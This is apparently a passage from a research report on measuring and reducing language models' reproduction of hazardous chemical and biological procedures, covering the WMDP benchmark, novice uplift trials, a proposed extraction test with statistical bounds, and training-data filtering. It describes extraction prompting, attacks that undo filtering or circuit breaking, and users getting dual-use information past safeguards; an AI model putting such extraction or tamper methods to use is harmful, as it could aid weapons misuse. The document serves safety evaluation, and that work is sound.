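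The holdout loss comparison resembles the correction for predictability that Meeus and colleagues used to look for memorised text, but it has a different purpose. Neither model needs to have generated the text, and the difference between their losses depends on how closely the text resembles the specialised material.

However, harmless text can resemble that material. A beekeeping model would probably also predict an article about wasps unusually well, and a model trained on papers about dangerous diseases might do the same for papers about vaccines. The method also can hardly detect individual errors. If someone changes one number in a 1,000-token manual, and the specialised model gives the new number a hundredth of the probability it gave the old one, the perplexity of the whole manual rises by less than 0.5%, although the wrong number might make the instructions useless.

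Building the detector also requires a collection of hazardous documents. The specialised model might itself be able to give dangerous advice, so its developers would have to protect it as carefully as the documents. Chen and colleagues used a large model for this method, which required much more computation than their small classifier. This would be less of a problem for checking a few hundred suspicious outputs than for scanning a whole corpus.

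### What the WMDP benchmark tests

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers, according to the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark*. Of these, 1,273 concern biology, 408 concern chemistry, and the rest concern computer security.

Li and colleagues first set out the stages through which someone might develop a weapon, and experts then wrote questions on knowledge relevant to those stages. The biology questions cover the history of biological weapons, research on viruses and laboratory methods, with an emphasis on diseases that spread from person to person. The chemistry questions range from the general properties of substances to obtaining, making, analysing and using them. They also cover explosives, so the chemistry score doesn't measure only knowledge of chemical weapons.

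A public test made of dangerous questions would itself reveal dangerous information, so the experts wrote questions about three kinds of safer knowledge, which they call precursors, neighbours and components. To test whether a model knew the bakery's secret ginger cake recipe, for example, an examiner could ask how ginger cakes rise (a precursor), how to bake a similar cake whose recipe is public (a neighbour) or how to make the icing (a component).

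A proxy is useful only if its scores rise and fall with the knowledge examiners care about. Li and colleagues had removed 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish, and used them as a private check. They tested two models before and after unlearning, which is further training intended to remove particular knowledge. Both times, each model scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones.

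This is good evidence that the public biology questions can stand in for more sensitive ones of the same kind. But the private questions came from the same project and were also multiple-choice, so the check doesn't show that the score predicts whether a model can give useful practical help. The check also didn't cover chemistry.

Li and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with a weapon. They don't take a high score as proof that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine separate facts into a working sequence of steps.

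### Shortcuts in the questions

Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer on WMDP biology questions scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. They also found that three models given only the possible answers, without the questions, scored between 50% and 55%.

All three models chose the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question. If they had been guessing independently at random, this would have happened for only about 20 questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions, leaving 868 that are harder to answer by shortcuts. The effect on a model that they had trained themselves was considerable:

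| Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% |
| The 405 with likely shortcuts | 73.3% |
| The remaining 868 | 43.2% |

The model scored 27.8 percentage points above random guessing on the full test but only 18.2 points above on the harder questions, which reduces its apparent knowledge by about a third.

Some of the 405 questions may still test real knowledge. If the answer choices are Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, a person can guess that the question asks for the capital of Australia and answer it from memory. *BenchMarker* (2026) separates such cases by asking models to guess the missing question, and counts a shortcut only if they choose the right answer but their guess doesn't match the real question. O'Brien and colleagues did not make this distinction, so they may have removed some good questions.

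They also made a version that computes the probability of each answer separately, adjusts for length and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. The model can't compare the answers because it isn't shown them together. This version works for only 1,076 of the questions, since some make no sense without the full list.

### Why a score says little about reproduction

A multiple-choice prompt already contains the correct answer, so a model that picks "ten minutes" from four kneading times may be unable to write the rest of the recipe. A model might also recite a recipe perfectly but do badly on questions about it, as the fact-sheet experiments in *FictionalQA* suggest.

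A benchmark score is also an average over many subjects. If a model has memorised one dangerous document that helps with a single biology question, its score would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives a 95% confidence interval of ±2.3 points for its model's biology score, so a change that small would be impossible to detect.

A high score could partly reflect memorisation, because many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model could answer from memorised facts without understanding the ideas behind them. The score doesn't show whether the model stores a paper's exact wording or learned the fact from another source. It also doesn't show whether the model would give the information to a user who asked for help.

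WMDP is therefore useful for comparing models' knowledge of a broad subject. To find out whether a model reproduces a particular document, an investigator has to examine the model's output or the probability it assigns to the document's text.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

It is hard to judge from a document alone whether its information is available elsewhere. A public page may be difficult to find, and a reader who finds it may be unable to use it. Uplift trials avoid this problem by measuring what people achieve with and without a model.

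Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report what was then the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. In one, 76 people could use the internet but no language models. In the other, 77 people could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that might have blocked some answers. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

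The participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes accurately, growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus used in gene therapy and measuring RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

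The main outcome was completing a core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the group with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This difference is far too small to show that models made people less successful, since one more success in the model group would have made the counts equal.

The trial also had a poor chance of detecting a benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. At the success rate observed in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is therefore compatible with both no effect and a substantial one.

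Results for individual tasks were somewhat more favourable to the models. In the group with models, 68.8% successfully grew cells, on average about six days earlier than the internet group, where 55.3% succeeded. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant. More people in the group with models also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 out of 100 novices would succeed using only the internet, the estimate implies that about 28 would succeed with a model, but the interval runs from about 15 to 52.

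The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison would have been with more successes. It also applies only to single tasks. Multiplying 1.4 by itself three times would not give the correct figure for the core sequence, which the statistical model estimated at only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The participants' experience shows why correct answers matter. They obtained usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but assembling DNA required exact details, which the models often got wrong. The group with models submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but its requests were correct about as often.

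Some skills are also hard to convey in writing. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may be better than text for teaching sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells by eye. If so, a novice with a complete and accurate copy of a protocol could still be unable to carry it out.

The trial differed from a real attempt because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not require participants to join the steps into one continuous project. They also did not measure how much of the models' advice was copied from training text, so the results measure the value of whole conversations rather than that of reproduced documents.

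### Computer-based tasks and newer models

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, they gave novices biology problems from eight sets, including multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

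Novices with models did better than human experts on three of the four sets that had expert results. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use language models or ask colleagues. The comparison shows what a novice can achieve with a model, but not that the novice is generally as capable as an expert.

The study also had few participants for its number of tasks. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks. The ten alternated between working with and without models, which accounts for differences in ability, but they are a narrow sample.

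The two studies can both be right, because a participant at a computer can submit the model's answer directly, while one in a laboratory has to turn it into physical work. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that people failed to get or recognise the models' best answers. This problem would probably be worse in a laboratory, where a mistake may not show for days.

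About 90% of the participants in the computer study said they had little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use biology, despite the models' safeguards. This suggests refusals were not the main obstacle to using the models for these tasks. It doesn't show that the participants could have obtained instructions for a weapon, since the tasks did not require any.

Both studies used models from mid-2025, so their results can't replace a trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and people may become better at using them. Software that connects a model to automated laboratory equipment could also reduce the need for manual skill.

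Developers' assessments from 2026 may not answer this question either. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* and *Beam Model Technical Report* compare the developers' models with other models, not with what a person can do using only the internet.

Some developers have also run trials with people. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons when it tested Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and the result contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. But Zhang and colleagues say that earlier uplift studies were very small, with perhaps eight to ten participants, and usually tested one model at a time.

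### Biological and chemical evidence

Written instructions may matter more for chemical harm than for biological harm. Work with living material depends on manual technique and on noticing when something has gone wrong. The laboratory trial suggests that a lack of these skills limits what a novice can do with text. In chemistry, a written procedure might capture more of the necessary information, because amounts and conditions are easier to describe than the appearance of healthy cells.

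Someone who knows a procedure still needs materials, equipment and a safe place to work. Li and colleagues point out that a person trying to make a chemical weapon would struggle to buy materials from ordinary suppliers, and that reactions requiring careful control are much harder outside a well-equipped laboratory. The person would also have to avoid attracting attention at every stage. If these are the main obstacles, a copied document would help less than its detail suggests.

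The consequences of success differ too. A disease that spreads from person to person could harm people far from where it was released, while the harm from a chemical weapon depends more directly on how much of the substance someone makes and uses. A small increase in the chance of success could therefore be more worrying for biological weapons than for chemical ones. This is a general argument, and none of the experiments above compared biological with chemical uplift.

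There is also much less evidence on chemistry than on biology. Both the laboratory uplift study and the computer-based one tested only biology. WMDP has about three times as many biology questions as chemistry questions, and Li and colleagues left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they were unsure that the benefits would outweigh the loss of useful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list and classifier were also for biology.

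The chemistry scores are less precise because they are based on only 408 questions. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, the model scored 64.6% on chemistry, plus or minus 4.5 points. A competing model, Qwen3-Coder, scored 65.9%, which is too close for the test to reliably distinguish the two. In an earlier version of the benchmark, nearly a third of the chemistry questions tested general knowledge about substances, which is far less than someone would need to make or use them.

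The search of the Apertus corpus does concern chemical weapons, but a count of documents can't fill this gap. The estimate from Hong and colleagues' trial can't fill it either, because it comes from tasks such as growing cells, and applying the factor of 1.4 to chemistry would be a guess.

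## Running a test for reproduction of dangerous procedures

A developer that can search its own training corpus could test directly whether its model reproduces dangerous procedures. Most of the methods it needs already exist in research on copyright, privacy and benchmarks. The assessment below combines them, but it is not an established standard, and how well its parts would work together is unknown.

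### The steps

1. Experts in biology and chemistry list the documents in the corpus that contain hazardous procedures, and mark the essential passages in each.
2. The developer samples outputs from ordinary requests and from deliberate attempts to obtain the procedures.
3. A program searches the corpus for text that also occurs in the outputs.
4. For each marked passage, the program measures near-verbatim recall, the share of the passage's words that an output reproduces in order.
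5. Experts grade the hits without knowing where they came from.
6. Other experts look for the same information with a web search.

Before sampling, the developer should write down which results would count as evidence for or against a problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, recommends setting such thresholds in advance.

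The list of hazardous documents is necessary because memorisation tests usually pick documents at random. If one document in 100,000 is hazardous, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. The test would then miss the problem even if the model could recite every hazardous document in the corpus. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) makes a similar point about personal information and recommends separate extraction rates for especially sensitive targets.

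The experts would start with documents that a filter has flagged. They would mark the essential passages so that a copied introduction doesn't raise the score. They should also group near-duplicates, since training on a slightly different copy still exposes the model to the content.

The hazardous documents need controls, which are similar documents published after the model's training data ended. Cooper and colleagues show why. An earlier study had searched for short prompts that would make a model produce a chosen sentence, and had found one for a famous quotation from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues repeated this with Llama 2 13B, then also found a prompt for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended. Producing the Gretzky quotation this way was therefore not enough to show that the model had memorised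 it.

Their test limits the false-positive rate for each document, but not for the whole list. At a rate of 1%, testing 500 documents could produce five false claims of memorisation on average, even if the model had memorised none of them.

To test ordinary use, the developer could sample real questions about biology and chemistry. To test deliberate attempts at extraction, authorised staff could prompt the model with the openings of documents and with requests that name a subject, title or author without quoting the text. The outputs should be long enough to contain a whole procedure. Barmina and colleagues stopped at 256 tokens, which is often too short. The developer should also run the test with and without refusals and output checks, because a model that refuses to recite a document may still have memorised it.

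The program can search the whole corpus for exact matches and use slower, looser methods on the short list of hazardous documents. The full search may also find hazardous documents that the experts missed. Long matches are much better evidence of memorization than short ones. Barmina and colleagues cite Cooper and colleagues' finding that OLMo 2 32B correctly continued 0.74% of training passages for 50 tokens, compared with 0.02% of passages from outside the training data. Recall hardly changes when one quantity is wrong, so the program should compare numbers, units and the order of steps separately.

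The graders should receive the hits mixed with harmless passages. They should also receive outputs that matched nothing, because a model can explain a procedure in new words. They would apply the five criteria of relevance, specificity, completeness, correctness and availability, judging availability only after the web search. At least two people should grade each passage, but their overall agreement can be misleading. If two graders each mark ten of 1,000 passages as hazardous and have none in common, they still agree on 98%. The developer should also report how often they agreed on passages that at least one of them marked.

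For the web comparison, searchers could get a description of the information and a fixed time, such as two hours, to find it. This takes much less work than an uplift trial. But experts are better at searching than novices, so the comparison may understate how much the model would help a novice. Searching an offline copy of the web would avoid giving a search company a list of what the developer considers dangerous, although the copy will lack some pages.

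The prompts and hits need at least as much protection as the hazardous documents, because together they show which prompts make the model reproduce hazardous text. The developer should keep them under the same restrictions as an index of hazardous documents and set a date for deleting them. Most staff don't need to read them. Someone calculating the error rates, for example, needs only a reference number and a grade for each passage.

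### What zero hits can show

Suppose the graders find no hazardous text in n independent outputs. If the true rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 10,000 independent outputs, the bound is about 0.0003. But the outputs are not independent if the developer takes ten samples from each of 1,000 prompts. In the extreme case, either all ten outputs from a prompt are hazardous or none are. The test then has only 1,000 independent results, and the bound is about 0.003.

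Most tests fall somewhere between these extremes. A standard approximation uses the correlation r between outputs from the same prompt, and m for the number of outputs per prompt:

effective number of outputs = total outputs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

| Correlation between outputs from one prompt | Effective number of outputs | Upper bound after zero hits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 3,571 | 0.0008 |
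| 0.5 | 1,818 | 0.0017 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.003 |

A test with no hits provides no information about this correlation. The results from Barmina and colleagues suggest that the correlation depends on the kind of prompt. With everyday sentences, at most 7.2% of prompts led to a long match in at least one of ten outputs, close to the roughly 8% expected if outputs were independent. With document openings, however, Comma's long matches came from far fewer prompts than independence would predict. The cautious bound of 0.003 is therefore more suitable for deliberate attempts.

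Barmina and colleagues calculate their uncertainty by repeatedly drawing prompts at random from the results, keeping each prompt's ten outputs together. This method works well when there are some hits, but when there are none, every draw also contains none, and the calculation wrongly gives an uncertainty of zero.

The bound also holds only if the search and the graders catch every hazardous output. If they catch only 80%, the developer should divide the bound by 0.8, which raises it from 0.0003 to about 0.0004.

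Even the lower bound would allow 3,000 hazardous answers a day on a service that gives 10 million. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million independent outputs without a hit. The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the sample, so testing everyday requests doesn't show what a determined misuser could obtain.

### Rare hazards and false alarms

The developer will probably need a classifier to choose passages for the graders, since people can't read millions of outputs. Suppose one passage in 100,000 is hazardous, and the classifier catches 99% of hazardous passages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. For 10 million passages, the results would be:

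| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hazardous passages | 99 | 1 |
| 9,999,900 harmless passages | 99,999 | 9,899,901 |

Only about one flag in a thousand is correct. At one minute per passage, reading all the flagged text would take nearly 1,700 hours, or about ten months of full-time work.

A second classifier with the same error rates would leave about 1,100 passages, 98 of them hazardous, if the two classifiers made unrelated mistakes. That assumption is optimistic because both might wrongly flag texts such as accident reports and laboratory safety manuals.

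Searching for passages that match the expert list before running the classifier can help more. If one in 100 of the matching passages is hazardous, about half of the original classifier's flags would be correct. But the search misses hazardous text in new wording, so the developer should still check some of the unmatched passages.

### Using perplexity to order the passages

The developer could rank passages by perplexity so that graders read the lowest-perplexity ones first. This takes almost no extra work because the token probabilities are available when the model generates the text. The ranking should use raw probabilities and leave out loops and repeated prompts.

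To find out whether the ranking works, the graders also need to read a random sample of the other passages. Suppose there are 100,000 passages. The graders read the 1,000 with the lowest perplexity and find eight hazardous ones. They then read 1,000 chosen at random from the remaining 99,000 and find two.

The hazard rate is 0.8% in the first group and 0.2% in the second, so the ranking seems to have helped graders find hazardous passages about four times as often. But finding two in 1,000 suggests that about 198 of the other 99,000 passages are hazardous. Grading only the first group would have found just eight of roughly 206, or 4%.

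Both figures are uncertain because the counts are small. The 95% interval for the number of hazardous passages among the remainder runs from about 24 to 714. If the random sample had contained none, the upper bound would still be nearly 300, so even that result would not show that the ranking finds most hazardous passages. A developer that reads only the lowest-perplexity passages can't know how many hazardous ones it has missed.

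Reviewers can also use the same random sample to test other rankings. If they find more hazardous passages for the same amount of reading by starting with the longest corpus matches, there is little reason to use perplexity.

### Invented procedures as stand-ins

A developer can practise most of the assessment without handling dangerous text. It could write several hundred invented procedures, such as how to tune a moon harp, with arbitrary quantities and steps. The invented documents in *FictionalQA* could serve as a pattern. The developer would then keep some procedures out of the training data as controls and include each of the others a known number of times, chosen at random.

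The developer could measure how reproduction rises with the number of copies and how often the model gets a quantity wrong. It could also test the whole assessment by telling the graders to treat every varnishing procedure as hazardous. If the model reproduces 50 of these procedures and the graders receive and recognise 40, the assessment catches 80%. The developer needs this figure to correct the bound after zero hits.

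*Hubble* provides a good template for the experiment. It trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. It first removed documents that matched the test texts from the corpus so that the counts would be accurate, then randomly assigned the texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The inserted text made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and did not reduce the models' general performance.

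Several of their results would help a developer plan such a test:

- For the same number of copies, memorisation was weaker in the larger corpus and stronger in the larger model.
- When the texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the final model did not memorise them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorised more than when they were spread throughout.
- For Wikipedia passages, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus showed a significant difference in its loss at four copies, but a test of exact continuation showed one only at 16.
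- A model that had seen a biography 16 times could supply missing details with close to 100% accuracy when the prompt contained most of the other details. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the name.

The timing result is a reason not to add stand-ins to a finished model through a little extra training. This would be cheaper than training a model from scratch, but the model would see the stand-ins at the very end of training, when it is most likely to memorise them.

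*Hubble* also includes models trained on varied paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies. These models could still supply the personal details. When the biographies were repeated many times and the prompt gave only a name, the larger one did better than the model trained on exact copies. A developer should therefore write some of its stand-ins in several versions and ask the model about their content, as well as check its output for copied text.

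Stand-ins can show how much a particular model memorises under known conditions, but those conditions may not hold for real hazardous documents. The developer may not know how many copies, translations and summaries of a real document are in the corpus. A real procedure also shares facts and vocabulary with ordinary scientific papers, so a model might reconstruct a step it had not memorised, whereas it has no comparable source for the steps of an invented procedure.

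The *Hubble* results on books suggest that related text may matter less for exact copying. The designers expected the models to memorise passages from popular books better because other documents discuss those books more. The smaller models showed no noticeable difference, and the larger ones showed only a slight one. However, these models are small by current standards, and results for novels may not apply to technical procedures.

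A chat model may also refuse to give a real hazardous procedure yet explain how to tune a moon harp. The stand-ins would then give a good estimate of what the model has stored but overstate how much an ordinary user would see.

### Google's screening of memorised text

Google already screens memorised outputs for personal data. *Gemma* (2024) tested 10,000 documents from each corpus with prefix extraction, then ran the memorised outputs through a Google Cloud tool that looks for personal data, such as names and email addresses, and sorts it into three levels of severity. The tool found nothing at the highest level but some possible personal data at the lower two.

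Later reports describe similar checks. *Gemma 2* (2024) again reports nothing at the highest severity level, and lower-severity personal information in 0.00026% of the memorised data. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports no personal information at any level in the outputs classified as memorised. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports the same for Google's Gemini 2 models.

A developer could reuse much of this process by replacing the personal-data detector with one for hazardous procedures. But hazardous procedures don't follow a fixed pattern as email addresses do, so recognising them requires understanding the text. The Google tool produces many false positives because it ignores context. This makes it more reassuring when the tool finds no personal data, provided it rarely misses real cases.

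The Google researchers tested Gemma 3 for knowledge of biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear hazards, and concluded that this knowledge was low. They used multiple-choice questions about biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and closed-ended questions about chemical hazards. Neither these questions nor the personal-data screen would show whether the model had memorised a hazardous document.

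A low memorisation rate also leaves few outputs to screen. If a model memorises 0.1% of 10,000 sampled documents, the detector has ten outputs to check. Finding nothing hazardous in ten independent outputs is compatible with up to 26% of memorised outputs being hazardous. The Gemma 3 Technical Report acknowledges a similar limit for personal data, describing the rate as below its detection thresholds rather than zero.

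### What a public report could disclose

The developer could publish most of the design and the overall results without aiding misuse. It could report the model version, the safeguards in use, the number of prompts and outputs, the sampling settings, the thresholds it set in advance and the number of hits with its uncertainty. It could also describe the graders' qualifications and agreement, summarise the web comparison and release all the stand-ins.

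The test report should withhold the list of hazardous documents, the prompts, the matching words and any breakdown that would identify a particular document. Even stating that the model reproduces 95% of an unnamed paper could be risky if the report also gives the paper's subject and year.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer can make such a report credible by giving the sensitive details to an independent organisation, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria, notes that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with such organisations.

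One of STREAM's 28 criteria is that a report include at least one example question and answer for each test, redacted where necessary. For a reproduction test, a stand-in would be a better example than a redacted item, since readers could see the whole text and check the scoring themselves. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM for benchmarks and stress that it assesses only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could meet the standard by fully describing a weak test.

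### Testing without the corpus

An outside evaluator can still do much of this work. If the model is open-weight, or its developer provides token probabilities, the evaluator can use Cooper and colleagues' test to compare older documents with similar ones published after the training cutoff. Using fewer of these newer documents as controls gives weaker evidence. With 99 controls, the test can't guarantee a false-positive rate below 1%. As with any extraction test, the model may have memorised a document even if the test doesn't detect it.

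An evaluator could also publish invented procedures online and wait for developers to collect them. Meeus and colleagues proposed this kind of trap for authors who want to know whether a model has trained on their books. The evaluator would have to plan well ahead and could not control how many copies remain after the developer removes duplicates. In their experiment, the traps became reasonably detectable only at 1,000 repetitions. Failure to detect a trap would therefore be weak evidence about whether the model had trained on a single hazardous page.

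The most direct approach is to grade the model's answers and compare them with the results of a web search, without tracing their source. Someone who wants to cause harm doesn't care whether the model copied a procedure or put it together itself. But if the evaluator finds a dangerous answer, only someone with access to the training data can look for the documents behind it.

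## Removing dangerous text from training data

A developer that finds hazardous documents in its corpus can delete them before it trains a model. Supporters of data filtering expect up to three benefits from this. If a developer deleted the bakery's ginger cake recipe, for example, the resulting model might:

- be unable to recite the recipe
- not know how to make the cake, in any wording
- be slow to learn the method if someone trained it on the recipe later.

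The slow relearning is called tamper resistance, and it matters most for open-weight models.

A filter can provide one of these benefits without the others. A model trained without the ginger cake recipe might still learn the method from a hundred others. Studies that filtered biological or chemical material measured the models' knowledge, and some also measured tamper resistance, but none tested whether the filtered models reproduced fewer dangerous passages. The direct evidence on reproduction comes from experiments with ordinary text.

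### Deleting extra copies

The easiest way to reduce verbatim reproduction is deduplication, which means deleting all but one copy of repeated text. Deduplication doesn't require anyone to judge which documents are dangerous.

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues reported in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) that one 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in C4, a large web corpus. Over 1% of the text that models trained on such corpora wrote without a prompt was copied word for word from the training data. The researchers then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original corpus and on two deduplicated versions, and counted exact matches of 50 tokens, as described in the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024). Deduplication cut unprompted copying to about a tenth of its original level. The models also needed fewer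 training steps to reach the same accuracy.

Later results were less impressive. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tested the same models and found that deduplication helped with passages that occurred up to about 100 times in the original corpus, but not with those that occurred more often. This is probably because popular passages exist in many slightly different versions, and the deduplication program misses some of them. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) found many such near-copies in The Pile. A tenth of the sequences that occur exactly 32 times there also have more than 32 near-copies.

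The developers of Pythia also released models trained on a deduplicated version of The Pile. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) found that these models memorised only slightly less than the originals, possibly because they went through the smaller corpus one and a half times. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) attributes the small effect to coarse deduplication. It also found that the deduplicated models seemed to emit training text at a higher rate, although researchers could extract slightly less in total.

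Deduplication would help with a hazardous document that hundreds of websites had copied, but not with one that occurs only once. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that models memorise some text even with little or no duplication, so a model might still memorise that document. Even when deduplication removes extra copies, the remaining one can still teach the model the document's content.

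### Reproducing text after its deletion

Deleting every copy of a passage might seem certain to prevent a model from reproducing it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) tested this directly:

1. The researchers trained a model and collected training sequences that it could complete word for word.
2. They deleted all training sequences that shared a run of n tokens with any of the collected ones.
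3. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text.

The new model could still complete a fraction of the deleted sequences exactly. This may be because near-copies escaped the deletion. If someone changes every fifth word of a passage, the new version shares no run of five words with the original, but a model could learn most of the passage from several such versions. The model may also complete some text by continuing a pattern, such as a numbered list.

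*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a similar experiment, in which researchers removed all exact copies of 1,000 memorised sequences from the training data of a 1-billion-parameter model. They also tracked which sequences they could extract at different points in training and found that the extractable sequences vary naturally. A model may therefore stop reproducing a passage for reasons unrelated to its deletion, so a fair test also needs a comparison model trained on the full data.

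The same test would work for hazardous documents. A developer could train one model with the documents and one without, then compare the probabilities the two models assign to passages from those documents. If the probability of a passage fell from 1% to one in a billion, the filter would have effectively prevented its reproduction. O'Brien and colleagues already have suitable pairs of models from *Deep Ignorance*, but used them to measure knowledge and tamper resistance. As a precaution, they have not released the documents they removed, so they are in the best position to run the test.

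### The two-stage filter of Deep Ignorance

The filter combines O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list with their classifier. It keeps every document that contains fewer than two of the listed terms and runs the classifier on the rest to determine which to remove.

Applying the list before the classifier saves a lot of computation. The list cleared 91.58% of the documents in the main corpus, so the classifier would have to process only the remaining 8.42%. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training a model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors.

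O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as Pythia. Training had a main phase of 500 billion tokens, from a web corpus that was already free of most duplicates, and a final phase of 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional text. They compared an unfiltered model with two filtered ones:

| Model | Main phase | Final phase |
|---|---|---|
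| Strong filter | Keyword list alone, 8.42% of documents removed | Keyword list alone, 9.36% removed |
| Weak filter | Keyword list alone, 8.42% removed | List and classifier, 4.96% removed |

The often-quoted figure of 8.42% is the share that the keyword list alone removed. Neither model is a test of the two-stage filter on the main corpus. Since the list has low precision on web text, most of the documents it removed were probably harmless.

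Even so, the researchers found no loss of general ability on tests of common sense, reading and academic subjects other than biology. Knowledge of the dangerous subject fell considerably. The filtered models did no better than chance on the version of the WMDP biology questions that scores each answer separately. On the 868 multiple-choice questions without likely shortcuts, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with circuit breaking, which is further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of text on a chosen subject.

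The main advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge. Even training only on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores. The filtered models also resisted further training on biology text related to biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the models with circuit breaking could resist.

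Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't much in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run a hundred steps of training can probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle for a misuser to be getting good training data. The WMDP datasets and tests, a fairly harmless substitute for the data a misuser would need, cost more than $200,000 to make.

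Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models answered well when they were given the summary. Circuit breaking reduced the models' ability to use the summaries, so the two safeguards complement each other. However, no combination of them withstood every attack the researchers tried.

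This weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the text to put in the prompt can usually read it without the model. The weakness could even be useful to a company that runs its own model. The company could train the model without dual-use material and give only vetted scientists access to a database containing that material.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on filtering by adding false information. They had another language model rewrite biology papers to include errors, some subtle and some obvious, and added the rewritten papers to the final phase of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions.

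Filtering also seems to work better at removing knowledge than at preventing harmful behaviour. In other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude without precise knowledge, whereas a scientific fact may come from a few documents that a filter can remove.

### Anthropic's experiment

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported a filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They first compared six ways to recognise harmful documents, including a large model that followed written instructions, a small model trained on labelled examples, a comparison of perplexities, a simple classifier based on pairs of words, and a search for certain names.

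They ranked most of the methods by F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A method that catches 90% of harmful documents with no false positives has an F1 score of 0.95. If half the documents are harmful, a method that flags every document scores 0.67.

The large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored highest at 0.96, and the small trained model came second at 0.94. The researchers used the small model because running the large one on the entire corpus would have cost too much. They then tried adding the large model as a second step, but this made the filter worse. With both steps, the score on harmful questions was slightly higher than with no filter.

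The second step in this kind of filter usually rechecks only the documents that the first has flagged. It can put a document back but can't catch one that the first step missed, so each mistake it makes weakens the filter. The test that ranked the large model first may not have revealed such mistakes, because it used answers that language models had written to exam questions, and these look very different from real web pages. Chen and colleagues offer this mismatch only as a possible explanation. They also suggest that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, in which case learning from examples would work better.

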